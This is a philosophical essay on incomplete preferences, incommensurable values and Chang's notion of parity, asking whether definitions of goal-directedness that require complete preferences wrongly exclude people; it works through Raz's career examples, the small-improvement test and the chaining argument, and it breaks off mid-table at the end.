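# Incommensurable values, parity and whether goal-directed agents must have complete preferences

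## The argument and what it has to show

Decision theory usually assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Philosophers and economists have long doubted that people meet this condition. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang argue that people often face options, such as two very different careers, where neither is better and the two are not equally good. Raz calls such options incommensurable. If people's preferences follow the value of the options in these cases, their preferences are incomplete.

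Such gaps matter for the study of goal-directedness because some definitions of it require complete preferences. They do so either explicitly or by describing the agent as maximising a utility function, which assigns each option a single number, with higher numbers for preferred options. People pursue goals if anything does, so a definition that excludes them looks mistaken.

A preference gap is a lack of preference between two options that persists after some small improvement or worsening of one of them. Suppose that Maya can rent a small flat five minutes from work or a cottage an hour away among fields, each for £1,000 a month. She has seen both homes and thought about them for a week, and she prefers neither. The landlord of the flat then takes £10 off the rent. Maya would rather have the flat at £990 than at £1,000, but she still does not prefer it to the cottage, so she has a preference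 gap between the two homes. If she had been indifferent, ranking the homes exactly equal, the £10 discount would have made her prefer the flat.

### The premises and their tests

The argument against a definition of goal-directedness runs as follows.

1. People are paradigm cases of goal-directed agents.
2. People have stable preference gaps.
3. The definition requires goal-directed agents to have complete preferences.
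4. So the definition misclassifies people.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the definition has to reject a premise or deny that the definition was meant to sort real agents into two groups.

Hardly anyone disputes that people pursue goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean something capable of deliberation and action, usually an individual person. But premise 1 has to hold for people as they are, with gaps in their preferences. A defender of completeness can reply that people are goal-directed only to the extent that their preferences are complete, and that their pursuit of goals breaks down where there are gaps. The test is whether people with gaps can make and carry out plans and avoid money pumps, which are series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leave the agent with something worse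 than it started with. If gaps regularly ruined people's projects, people with gaps would be poor examples of goal-directed agents, and a definition could reasonably exclude them.

The claim that people have stable gaps takes the most work to establish. Philosophers look for candidates with the small-improvement test, in which they improve one option slightly, as Maya's landlord did, and ask whether the person now prefers it. Then they have to exclude rival explanations, chiefly that the person does not know enough about the options or that words like "better" are vague. If the candidate began as a claim about the value of the options, they also have to show that people's preferences have the same gap. Gaps should also affect behaviour in ways that an experiment can detect.

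The claim would fail if apparent gaps in people's preferences always closed in the same way once they learned more or thought harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes such incompleteness as resolvable in exactly one way, because the person already has a complete ranking but has not yet discovered it. The argument instead needs cases where several resolutions are open and the person settles on none, or where no resolution is available. The encyclopedia's examples of the last kind include someone who cannot say whether they would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

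Checking premise 3 means reading the definition closely. A definition can require completeness without using the word, or seem to require it when something weaker would satisfy it, such as a ranking of the few options the agent actually faces. Premise 3 fails for any definition that people with gaps in their preferences already meet.

### Why one utility function cannot represent a gap

Write x ≽ y for "the agent weakly prefers x to y", meaning that the agent finds x at least as preferable as y. The agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. The agent is indifferent when both hold. Completeness is then the condition that

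for all x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x.

Where neither holds, the agent's preferences are incomplete.

Maya's reaction to the £10 counts against indifference only if her preferences are transitive: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. If she were indifferent between the flat and the cottage, transitivity would require her to prefer the cheaper flat to the cottage, since she prefers the cheaper flat to the more expensive one. She does not, so either she was never indifferent or her preferences are not transitive. Preferences can fail to be transitive when people cannot perceive small differences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups but still prefers the first cup to the last. That explanation does not fit Maya, who can distinguish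 both the two prices, £990 and £1,000, and the two homes.

A utility function u represents an agent's preferences when u(x) ≥ u(y) holds if and only if x ≽ y. For a finite set of options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness is required because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. If either of Maya's homes gets a higher number than the other, the function represents her as preferring that home, which she doesn't. If the two homes get the same number, the flat at £990 must still get a higher number than the flat at £1,000, and so a higher number than the cottage. The function then represents her as preferring the cheaper flat to the cottage, which she doesn't either.

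Several utility functions taken together can do what one cannot. Suppose that one function gives most weight to Maya's journey to work and another to her peace and quiet, with these invented numbers:

| | Flat at £1,000 | Flat at £990 | Flat at £500 | Cottage at £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the journey | 10 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Weight on quiet | 5 | 6 | 12 | 9 |

The unanimity rule counts an option as preferred only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Both functions rank the flat at £990 above the flat at £1,000, so Maya prefers it at £990. They rank the flat and the cottage differently, and still do after a £10 discount on the flat, which produces the gap in the story. At £500, both functions rank the flat above the cottage, so Maya prefers the flat. An agent with such gaps can therefore still have many firm preferences, including preferences between very different things.

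When the options carry risk, expected utility takes the place of utility. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, write the rule for a set U of utility functions as

p ≽ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for all u in U,

where E[u(p)] is the average utility of the gamble p, weighted by probability. If U has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility and the gaps vanish.

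The formula does not show why a person has several utility functions. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) suggest that a set of utilities can express a person's lack of confidence in their own tastes, perhaps because they have not had time to think them through. The set might equally describe someone who has thought for years and still finds that the considerations do not settle the matter. Only the second person clearly has a stable gap in their preferences.

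### Completeness in the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern

The best-known reason for describing agents by a single utility function is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and satisfy two conditions on how probabilities combine (continuity and independence), then for some utility function, the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

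The theorem relies on completeness to turn preferences into numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Cardiff the number 1 and Amsterdam 0. To find Bangkok's number, we offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok gets the number 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

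The procedure needs a break-even point, but a traveller might not have one. They might take Bangkok whenever the chance of Cardiff is below 0.6, take the lottery whenever it is above 0.9, and have no preference in between. Bangkok then has a range of numbers from 0.6 to 0.9 instead of a single number, and each number in the range belongs to a different utility function in the set.

So the theorem assumes completeness. It cannot show that people's preferences are complete, or that any other agent's must be, and anyone who believes so needs a separate argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote, in a passage quoted at the head of Nielsen and Rigotti's paper, that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for a person who can neither state a preference nor call the options equally desirable. They regarded how often this happens as a question of fact that deserved further study.

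The mathematician and economist Robert Aumann went further in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), calling completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of the theory. Other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose. Some of the decisions it covers are so hypothetical that nobody will ever face them, and others are too complex for intuition to handle. Aumann's example is a person who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefers the lottery when the odds are reversed, and will not name the exact odds at which the preference flips. Aumann saw no reason why rationality should require the person to name them.

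Much of utility theory holds without the completeness axiom. Aumann showed that there is still a utility function that gives x a higher number than y whenever the person prefers x to y. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, and many different functions meet this condition. Aumann (1964), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, withdrew one of the original theorems as stated and gave conditions under which it is true, such as when a finite number of linear functions defines the preference order. The objection to completeness does not depend on this mathematical correction.

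Many philosophers now agree with Aumann about what rationality requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person's preferences have some coherent completion, a complete ranking that keeps all the existing strict preferences and fills in the gaps. This is much weaker than requiring complete preferences, and Maya meets it because either of the two functions in the table is such a completion.

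### Value, preference and choice

The word "incomplete" can describe the values of the options, a person's preferences, or the pattern of a person's choices. In Maya's case, a gap in value would mean that neither home is better for her and they are not equally good. That depends on the homes and on what makes a home good for her, and she could be mistaken about it. A gap in her preferences is a fact about her attitudes. A gap in her choices would be a pattern that fits no single ranking. Over many similar occasions, she would sometimes take the flat and sometimes the cottage, and a £10 difference in price either way would not change this, although she would never pay £1,000 for a flat she could have for £990.

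A person's preferences can differ from what is better for her. Maya might prefer the cottage even though neither home is better, or she might have no preference even though the flat would suit her better. Whether or not she has a preference, she will have to sign one of the leases or go without a home.

Theorists disagree about how far preference differs from choice. According to what economists call revealed preference theory, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, preferences are then automatically complete, provided that the agent must choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that one option is more desirable, which helps to explain the choice. On that view, completeness is open to doubt. For example, it is far from obvious that a person must be able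 to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) treat the two notions separately within one theory. They call completeness "almost a truism" for preferences inferred from a consumer's choices. It does imply that the person will choose the same way under the same conditions, but no single choice between two options can refute it. Their model therefore has two rankings. One contains only the preferences that the decision maker could defend to any reasonable person, and it is usually incomplete. The other is complete, because the decision maker must eventually choose, and it contains choices that nobody could show to be wrong. They compare the incomplete ranking to criminal law, where the court acquits by default when the evidence leaves guilt in doubt.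 The court reaches a verdict in every case, but this doesn't show that the evidence was always decisive.

Evidence about value, preferences or choice does not by itself settle what is true of the other two. Even if an argument that two careers are incommensurable in value is convincing, the people choosing between them may still have firm preferences. That people always pick something in the end does not show that their preferences are complete. Nor does inconsistent choice by itself show that preferences are incomplete, since a person who takes the flat on Monday and the cottage on Tuesday may be indifferent, may have made a slip, or may have changed their mind. Letting people decline to choose also causes problems. Nielsen and Rigotti warn that if an experimenter picks an option at random whenever a subject answers "I do not know", the subject may give that answer because they like the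 random draw.

The objector also has to be clear about which definition is under attack, because the conclusion follows only if premises 2 and 3 are about the same thing. If the definition requires complete judgments of desirability, a lasting gap in a person's judgments is enough for the objection. A definition that requires only choices that fit some ranking is harder to attack. Raz and Chang argue mainly about value, so an objector who uses their cases against this second definition has to show that the gap in value produces a gap in preference, and that the gap in preference shows up in what people do.

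## Finding a candidate gap with the small-improvement test and Raz's examples

Maya's landlord ran the small-improvement test by accident. Running it on purpose takes two options, A and B, and a third option, A+, which is A with some small advantage added. Philosophers usually state the test in terms of value:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
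4. So A and B are not equally good.

By Premise 1, neither A nor B is better than the other, so they are either equally good or incommensurable. If they were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A, so it would be better than B, which contradicts Premise 3. A and B are therefore incommensurable.

The same reasoning works for preferences, and writing it in symbols shows where it relies on transitivity. Suppose an agent has no strict preference between A and B, strictly prefers A+ to A, and does not strictly prefer A+ to B. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

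- Since A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, transitivity gives A+ ≽ B.
- The agent does not strictly prefer A+ to B, so B ≽ A+ must hold too.
- Since A ≽ B and B ≽ A+, transitivity gives A ≽ A+, which contradicts the strict preference for A+ over A.

So the agent is not indifferent between A and B. Since the agent has no strict preference between them either, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, and completeness fails. The derivation uses transitivity twice, so anyone who rejects transitivity can accept all the premises and still call the agent indifferent.

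The small-improvement argument was applied to preferences before it was applied to value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, published a version in 1958 and credited it to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, and the philosopher Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. In the mid-1980s Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Raz applied the same reasoning to value. Parfit imagined a literary prize with three contenders, a novelist and two poets. The novelist is neither better nor worse than the first poet, and the second poet is slightly better than the first. If the novelist and the first poet were equally good, the second poet would have to be better than the novelist, but Parfit thought the second poet need not be.

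*Judging Without Scales* (Grant 2014) finds a similar thought in John Mackie's 1977 criticism of Ronald Dworkin, who held that even hard legal cases almost always have one right answer. Mackie asked whether Peter is more like his brother James or his brother John. Peter might resemble James in some ways and John in others, with no objective reason to give either set of resemblances more weight. One more small resemblance to James would settle the question if the two sets were exactly balanced, but here it would not. Mackie thought the arguments on the two sides of a lawsuit could be related in the same way.

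The version of the small-improvement test Luce published finds gaps in preferences directly. Parfit's and Raz's versions find gaps in value and leave open what the person choosing prefers.

### Law and music in numbers

Suppose a graduate can become a lawyer on £60,000 a year or a musician on £40,000. Music also offers one unit of creative value, which law lacks. The graduate has two utility functions. Each £1,000 of pay is worth one point on both, but a unit of creative value is worth 10 points on one and 30 on the other.

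| | Music at 40 | Law at 45 | Law at 60 | Law at 61 | Law at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative value worth 10 | 50 | 45 | 60 | 61 | 75 |
| Creative value worth 30 | 70 | 45 | 60 | 61 | 75 |

With law at 60, one function puts law ahead by 60 to 50 and the other puts music ahead by 70 to 60. By the unanimity rule, the graduate prefers neither. If the law firm adds £1,000, law rises to 61 on both functions, so the graduate prefers the higher salary to the lower one. But the second function still puts music ahead, at 70, so the graduate does not prefer law to music even with the raise. All the premises of the test hold, and the graduate has a preference gap.

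Enough money would close it. Write p for law's pay in thousands of pounds. One function ranks law higher when p is more than 40 + 10, and the other ranks music higher when p is less than 40 + 30, so the gap lasts while

50 < p < 70.

Below 50 the graduate prefers music, and above 70 they prefer law. At exactly 50 or 70 one function has a tie, so the verdict depends on whether the rule requires a higher number from every function or only one that is at least as high. The gap is 20 wide because the two functions differ by 20 points on creative value. If both assigned it 20 points, the range would shrink to a single salary, £60,000, at which the graduate would be indifferent. Another £1,000 would then make them prefer law.

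The sharp edges at 50 and 70 are a simplification in the model. A real graduate could hardly name the salary at which their hesitation would end. Boot's *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017) argues that in many conflicts between incommensurable values, determinate weights do not exist. On that view, neither 10 nor 30 nor any number in between is the correct weight for creative value. The two functions still show what the test detects, which is that the person has reasons supporting different options, and a little more money does not change which option each reason supports.

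### How to run the test, and how it misleads

The three judgments have to compare the options in the same respect. Chang argues in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on incommensurability, that every comparison needs a covering consideration, the respect in which one thing is better than another. Philosophy may be better than the game of pushpin at giving people a kind of understanding and worse at helping them relax, but it makes no sense to ask which is better in no respect at all. Some supposed cases of incomparability disappear once the respect is named, as when cheese and chalk are compared as housewarming gifts and cheese is better.

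People often change the covering consideration without noticing, particularly when they are stuck. In one of Chang's examples, the judge of a piano competition must award first prize for musical talent but cannot rank the two finalists. The judge might fall back on who had the more delightful phrasing, or on whose victory would please the sponsor, who is one finalist's uncle. That produces a winner but leaves the question about talent unanswered. The graduate might likewise compare law and music as careers, then judge the extra £1,000 by what their parents would say. Because the graduate's answers would then rest on different considerations, no conclusion would follow from combining them.

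The improvement also has to be large enough that the person prefers A+ to A, which the tester must check separately. If the law firm added a penny a year, the graduate would probably not care, and their continuing lack of preference between law and music would be no evidence of a gap. Boot similarly says that each option in the original pair needs a significant advantage over the other. A society with much more liberty and only trivially less equality is better, other things being equal, even if liberty and equality are hard to weigh against each other in general.

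Even a noticeable improvement can give a misleading result if the person's judgment is coarse. Suppose a second graduate has a single utility function but notices only differences of more than 5 points. Law scores 60 and music 62, so this graduate has no preference between them. Law with a bonus scores 66. The graduate prefers it to law without the bonus, because the difference is 6 points, but not to music, because the difference is only 4. The second graduate therefore gives exactly the same answers as the first, despite having only one way of valuing careers. If we call this graduate's lack of preference indifference, then that indifference is not transitive, as with the drinker who cannot taste one grain of sugar, and the derivation fails at the step that assumes transitivity.

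Larger improvements distinguish the two graduates. For the second, law and music are within 5 points of each other, so any improvement of more than 10 puts law more than 5 points ahead, and the graduate will then prefer it. In general, a fixed threshold cannot explain a lack of preference that persists after an improvement more than twice the threshold's size. The first graduate cares about £1,000 and still has no preference after a rise of £9,000. This reasoning assumes that people judge unlike careers as finely as they judge two salaries. Someone who judges careers less finely might lack a preference out of ignorance, because they have a complete ranking but cannot make it out.

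The test can also miss a real gap. Suppose law starts at 69.5. An extra £1,000 takes it past 70, and the first graduate now prefers law, as an indifferent person would. Lowering the pay by £1,000 instead puts law at 68.5, which is still inside the gap, so the graduate still prefers neither, whereas an indifferent person would now prefer music. A careful tester therefore worsens each option as well as improving it.

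Grant argues that even a large improvement may fail to make one option uniquely correct, which Boot calls the large improvement phenomenon. Boot's main example is a health budget that can treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Half the patients have a serious form of a disease and would each gain one quality-adjusted life year, the equivalent of a year in full health. The other half have a milder form and would each gain two. The first group has the greater need, but the second would benefit more. Someone torn between treating one group or the other would probably still be torn if patients in the second group would each gain 2.1 years, and perhaps even if they would gain 2.5. It is hard to attribute such a wide gap to inattention, although the person may still not know some fact or principle that would settle the matter.

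### Raz on careers and companionship

Raz's best-known case, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is a person who can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They do not seem equally good either, because if they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Chang instead adds ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary, which does not seem to make the musical career better either. Raz calls the two careers incommensurable, by which he means "incomparable". Chang holds that such careers may be comparable because they are on a par.

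The example is persuasive because it is ordinary, and many people remember a choice like it. Raz thought such choices were very common. *Raz on practical reason and political morality* (Floyd, 2016) illustrates the view with fox-hunting and chess, medicine and law, and bravery and compassion. But an example depends on the reader's agreement, and a reader who thinks the clarinettist's life is plainly better will not find a gap there. The claim that people in general have gaps requires only that each person faces some pair for which all the judgments hold, and that pair can differ from person to person.

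Raz's other case concerns money and companionship. Suppose someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would refuse, and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. Yet many of them would take a better-paid job that kept them away from home for just as long. Raz explains the difference by what the acts symbolise. A job is part of a life that also includes a marriage, and people may balance the two in their own way, whereas accepting money for not seeing someone expresses a lack of loyalty to them.

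Raz then asks what a person must believe for the refusal to have that meaning. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs his answer as an argument by elimination. The person cannot think that the money is worth more than the relationship, or as much, since neither belief would express a high regard for the relationship. According to Raz, they also do not think that the relationship is worth more. If they did, they should be glad to buy friends at a good price, but they are no more willing to buy friends than to sell them. They must therefore believe that companionship and money are incommensurable. For Raz this belief "is itself a qualification for having certain relations", much as respect for another person is. In his view, people who rank money above friends are not mistaken, but they are incapable of having friends.

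Chang finds the elimination too quick. Suppose the choice is between a friendship and one dollar. Someone who judges the friendship to be worth more can still be a friend, and one might expect every real friend to make that judgment. Or suppose a philosopher asks someone who has never considered the question whether friendship and money are comparable. It would be absurd if their answer showed that none of their past relationships were friendships. Willingness to sell a friend for a dollar might show something like that, but a theoretical opinion about comparability does not. Chang's own explanation is that friendship is "emphatically" better than money. It belongs to a higher rank, so haggling over it is insulting even though the comparison has a clear answer.

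A further objection is that Raz makes incommensurability relative to convention. Raz holds that social conventions determine what friendship is, including what friends must believe. If those beliefs also determine whether friendship and money are incommensurable, the two can be incommensurable for people who take part in the practice of friendship but commensurable for people who do not. Chang objects that this leaves no neutral standpoint from which to ask whether they really are incommensurable. Even if friends must believe that friendship and money are incommensurable, that belief could be false.

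Raz has a partial reply. Floyd explains that, for Raz, most values depend on social practices without being relative to them. Nobody could play chess in a society without the game, but outsiders can understand what is good about it, because it lets players show ingenuity, which is a general value. The conventions of friendship might similarly create a good that anyone can recognise, including people who have no friends. This protects the value of friendship from relativism, but it does less to support the claim about incommensurability, because an outsider can understand the good of friendship and still think it better than money.

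For the argument about goal-directedness, the companionship case has a more basic weakness, because it fails the small-improvement test for preferences. The spouse who turns down a million pounds to keep the month together firmly prefers to refuse, and would also refuse a million and ten pounds. A single utility function that assigns a high enough number to refusing can represent both choices. The person choosing between law and music has no such settled preference, so the careers are a much better candidate for a gap. Chang's charge of relativity also does not apply to the careers, because nobody has to believe that law and music are incommensurable to be a lawyer or a clarinettist.

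### Reasons, the will and Regan's objection

If neither career is better, we still need to explain how people choose one. Raz contrasts two pictures of human action. On the rationalist picture, people typically do what they think they have the strongest reason to do. Raz defends the classical picture, in which reasons make several options eligible and the person chooses among them. Floyd quotes Raz's summary: "In typical situations, reason does not determine what is to be done."

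Comparison still narrows the options on the classical picture. The graduate can rule out careers that are worse than law or worse than music, and may be left with a handful. Choosing among those is a matter for the will, which Raz defines as the ability to choose and to act intentionally. Exercising it is not a further piece of reasoning. *Charity or char*, a Times Higher Education review of Raz's *Engaging Reason*, gives the everyday example of someone who could spend a pay rise on charity or on a cleaner. Both options are rationally eligible, so the person simply has to decide, and either choice is justified because it is among the eligible options.

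Chang doubts that eligibility can justify a choice without a comparison. Suppose you go out to dinner instead of staying home to grade papers, because dinner will be fun. That reason looks sufficient until we learn that the dinner will be mildly amusing and the papers hilarious. For Chang, the fun of the dinner justifies going only because of how the dinner compares with the alternative, and the same holds for every other justification. Raz can accept that going to dinner is unjustified in this case. If fun is what matters and the papers are more fun, then the dinner is worse and was never eligible. The example shows that a justified choice requires the person to have ruled out better options, but not that the remaining options must also stand in some positive relation to each other, which is the point on which Raz and Chang disagree.

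Donald Regan, who holds that of any two things one is always better or the two are equally good, objects that a choice is unintelligible if reasons do not settle it. Suppose the graduate becomes a lawyer and explains this by mentioning the salary and the interesting cases. If asked why they chose law rather than music, they can only repeat those attractions, which would have been there even if they had chosen music. Their reasons seem to explain why law was a sensible choice, but not why they made it.

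In *Beyond Rationalism*, Bridges (2023) also asks how reasons can explain the particular choices people make if reasons do not usually single out one option, and describes Raz as accepting the uncomfortable conclusion that they cannot. In the abstract of *Incommensurability and agency*, Raz (1999) says that reasons alone cannot explain what we want. It is still disputed whether this makes the choice unintelligible.

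By Raz's stricter standard, an action is unintelligible only if we cannot see what the person finds good about it. Floyd reports the example of someone who wants to paint potatoes green for no further reason. But we can see what the graduate finds good about law, and we could have seen what they found good about music. Other facts about the graduate may explain why they chose law over music. Raz thinks that people ordinarily pursue whichever eligible option appeals to them, perhaps because of their taste, character or mood. Once they adopt a goal, it gives them new reasons, which grow stronger with the time and effort they put in. After ten years, the graduate may have an excellent reason to stay in law that they did not have when they chose it.

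Someone on Regan's side can reply that the graduate's taste either gives them a reason or merely causes their choice, as a coin toss might. If greater enjoyment is a reason to choose law, law seems to be the better career for them, and there may have been no gap to begin with. Raz's best answer is probably that taste can be a reason without deciding the comparison. Greater enjoyment counts in favour of law, but the small-improvement test already shows that one added advantage need not make law the better career, and the inclination that finally moves the graduate may count for no more than such an advantage.

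Reasons also fail to settle which of two identical tins of soup a shopper takes, but no one finds that puzzling. The choice between careers differs because more depends on it. It is uncomfortable to think that reasons could fail to settle a decision that will shape the next forty years, and more uncomfortable when one person decides for others. Grant discusses an English case in which a woman who had lost her ovaries wanted to use embryos she had created with a former partner, who had since withdrawn his consent. Lord Justice Sedley thought that weighing two such incommensurable interests would yield a decision that "might be capable of being explained but would be practically impossible to justify". Raz's view of personal choices is nearly the reverse, since the graduate's choice is justified whichever way it goes but their reasons cannot fully explain it. A private person can live with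 that more easily than a court can, because the graduate owes nobody an explanation.

Regan's objection counts against gaps only if a person's reasons always fully explain why they chose one option over another. On the rationalist picture they do, but Raz's examples are meant to cast doubt on that picture, so assuming it here would beg the question. Ordinary experience does not obviously support the assumption either. People who have made a hard choice between careers can often say a great deal in favour of the one they took, and admit that they could have said as much for the other.

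## Chang's case that such options are on a par

In the case of law and music, the small-improvement test shows only that neither career is better and that they are not equally good. Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable, but this follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and argues that it is false. On Chang's view, two things can also be on a par, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.

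The thesis is attractive because it holds for lengths and weights. One plank must be longer than another, shorter, or the same length. Chang's *Hard Choices* questions the analogy between values and these quantities. Values such as justice and beauty vary in quality as well as amount, so we have no strong reason to expect them to be structured like length.

Chang denies that the thesis is true by definition, as it would be if "incomparable" just meant that none of the three relations holds. She imagines a person who recognises only "better" and "worse", and who therefore calls two equally good things incomparable. We would think that this person had overlooked a way of comparing them, so our ordinary notion of comparability does not include a fixed list of relations. Chang instead defines comparability using a distinction between positive relations, which describe how two things are related,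 and negative ones, which describe only how they are not related. "Better than" and "equally good" are positive, while "not worse than" is negative. Two things are comparable if at least one positive relation holds between them. Whether "on a par" is a positive relation is then a substantive question.

### The chaining argument

Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Chang argues that they are still comparable. She imagines a sculptor exactly like Michelangelo except slightly less creative in one respect, then another who is slightly worse, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable.

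Chang then goes back up the chain, using the principle that a small change in a single respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, numbers the sculptors from S₀ (Talentlessi) to Sₙ (Michelangelo), which gives the following argument:

1. Mozart is comparable with S₀.
2. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the chain, Mozart is comparable with the next.
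3. So Mozart is comparable with Sₙ, who is Michelangelo.
4. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative.
5. So a fourth positive relation holds between them.

The small-improvement test supports line 4, and the chain supports line 3. The argument needs both, because Mozart and Michelangelo might be incomparable without the chain, and one might be more creative than the other without the test. The argument does not assume that comparability is transitive, since it compares every sculptor directly with Mozart.

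A similar chain connects the graduate's careers. Law at £45,000 is worse than music at £40,000 on both of the graduate's ways of weighing pay against creative value, so the two are comparable. Suppose the lawyer's pay then rises by £1,000 at a time. If no single raise can make the careers incomparable, they are still comparable when law pays £60,000, although neither is then better and they are not equally good.

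Chang limits the principle to cases where we compare things by balancing their merits against each other. It can fail where we compare them by a rule. Suppose that nobody can weigh your well-being against mine, so we use the Pareto rule, which ranks one state above another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If we write each state as your well-being followed by mine, the rule cannot rank (10, 9) against (9, 10). But if we raise your well-being in the second state from 9 to 10, it becomes (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so one small change has made incomparable states comparable.

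A series of small changes can also introduce a new value. In Chang's example, a lawyer whose salary rises from $82,000 to $515,600 joins the upper class at some point, after which the careers differ in more than salary. Chang needs only one series that introduces no new value, and the series of sculptors seems to be one.

### Whether the chain is a sorites

The chaining argument resembles a sorites argument, a well-known kind of fallacy that relies on vagueness. For example, someone with £1 is not rich, and an extra £1 never makes a person rich, so repeating the step "proves" that someone with £1 million is not rich. Each step seems true because no exact sum marks the point at which people become rich.

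Chang replies that some sound arguments have the same form. Zero is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number always gives another, so every number we reach this way is a natural number. The form is suspect only if the key term is vague, and "comparable" may not be vague. One thing can be much better or slightly better than another, but it is odd to call two things more or less comparable. Chang does not treat this point as decisive and relies mainly on separate arguments that cases like Mozart and Michelangelo are not borderline cases of "better".

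Elson objects that these separate arguments miss the vagueness that matters. Someone might hold that Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi and clearly incomparable with Michelangelo, but that the boundary between comparable and incomparable cases is vague. On this view Michelangelo is not a borderline case, just as a millionaire is not a borderline case of being rich. Chang's principle would still seem true, for the same reason it seems true that gaining £1 cannot make anyone rich.

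If the boundary is sharp instead, then some sculptor in the chain is comparable with Mozart while the next, who is only slightly better, is not. Chang's principle directly rules this out, but then her argument depends entirely on the case for the principle, which the chain does not strengthen.

Elson accepts that this does not prove Chang's argument fallacious. A millionaire is obviously rich, so we know that the argument about wealth goes wrong, but it is not obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. The objection still damages Chang's case, because she offers the chain as a reason for people like Raz to change their minds, and Elson has shown how they can explain the appeal of the principle without accepting it.

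### Boot's and Andersson's doubts about the principle

Boot (2008) argues in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* that small changes can alter the kind of comparison we have to make. Suppose career B scores 5 for salary and 10 for working environment, while career C scores 1 and 5. B is better in both respects, so we can rank the careers without weighing salary against environment. But if C's salary score rises one point at a time, C will have the better salary once it passes 5, while B still has the better environment. We can then rank them only by trading salary against environment. Raz and Chang disagree about whether such trade-offs are always possible, so Chang cannot assume that they are.

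Chang can respond by starting the chain at a point where a trade-off is already needed, such as law at £45,000, which pays more than music but is still the worse career. Boot replies that when one advantage is trivial beside the other, we can set it aside without really weighing the two. Boot cites a similar view from Raz, that a large amount of one good may be better than a certain amount of another, even if a smaller amount of the first would be incomparable with it. The creative value of music might clearly outweigh an extra £5,000 a year but be incomparable with an extra £20,000. This position is consistent. It implies that the two careers stop being comparable at some point as the lawyer's pay rises, which sounds strange if the point is exact but much less so if it is vague, as Elson suggests.

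A more general worry is that, in relying on the principle, Chang assumes what she has to prove. Andersson raises it in *Parity and Comparability* (2016) and sets it out in more detail in *How It All Relates* (2017). Plausibly, any difference between two things consists of a finite number of small differences, each in one respect. Mozart is comparable with himself, and we can imagine changing him in such small steps until the result is Michelangelo. If no step can introduce incomparability, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and the argument doesn't need Talentlessi. The same reasoning makes any two things comparable, apart from those we compare by a rule.

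Chang states the principle only for things that differ greatly in the kind of value they have, which Mozart and a slightly altered Mozart do not. Andersson drops this restriction, reasoning that incomparability is even less likely between similar things. Chang might also welcome a principle that rules out almost all incomparability, since *The Possibility of Parity* presents parity as a threat to most existing arguments for incomparability. But such a principle will not persuade anyone who already believes in incomparability, and Chang supports the principle mainly by its intuitive appeal.

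The chaining argument therefore does not establish that parity exists, but it gives some support to people who already find it hard to believe that nothing can be said about how two great artists compare. Andersson thinks that ignorance and vagueness can explain all the hard cases, but has continued to work on parity. In *Persistent Value Relations*, Andersson and Garcia (2025) analyse "stubborn" varieties of both parity and equality.

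### What kind of relation parity would be

Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that some fourth relation exists. *Hard Choices* describes the relation in terms of whether the difference in value between two options favours one of them and whether that difference is greater than zero.

| | Favours one option | Greater than zero |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
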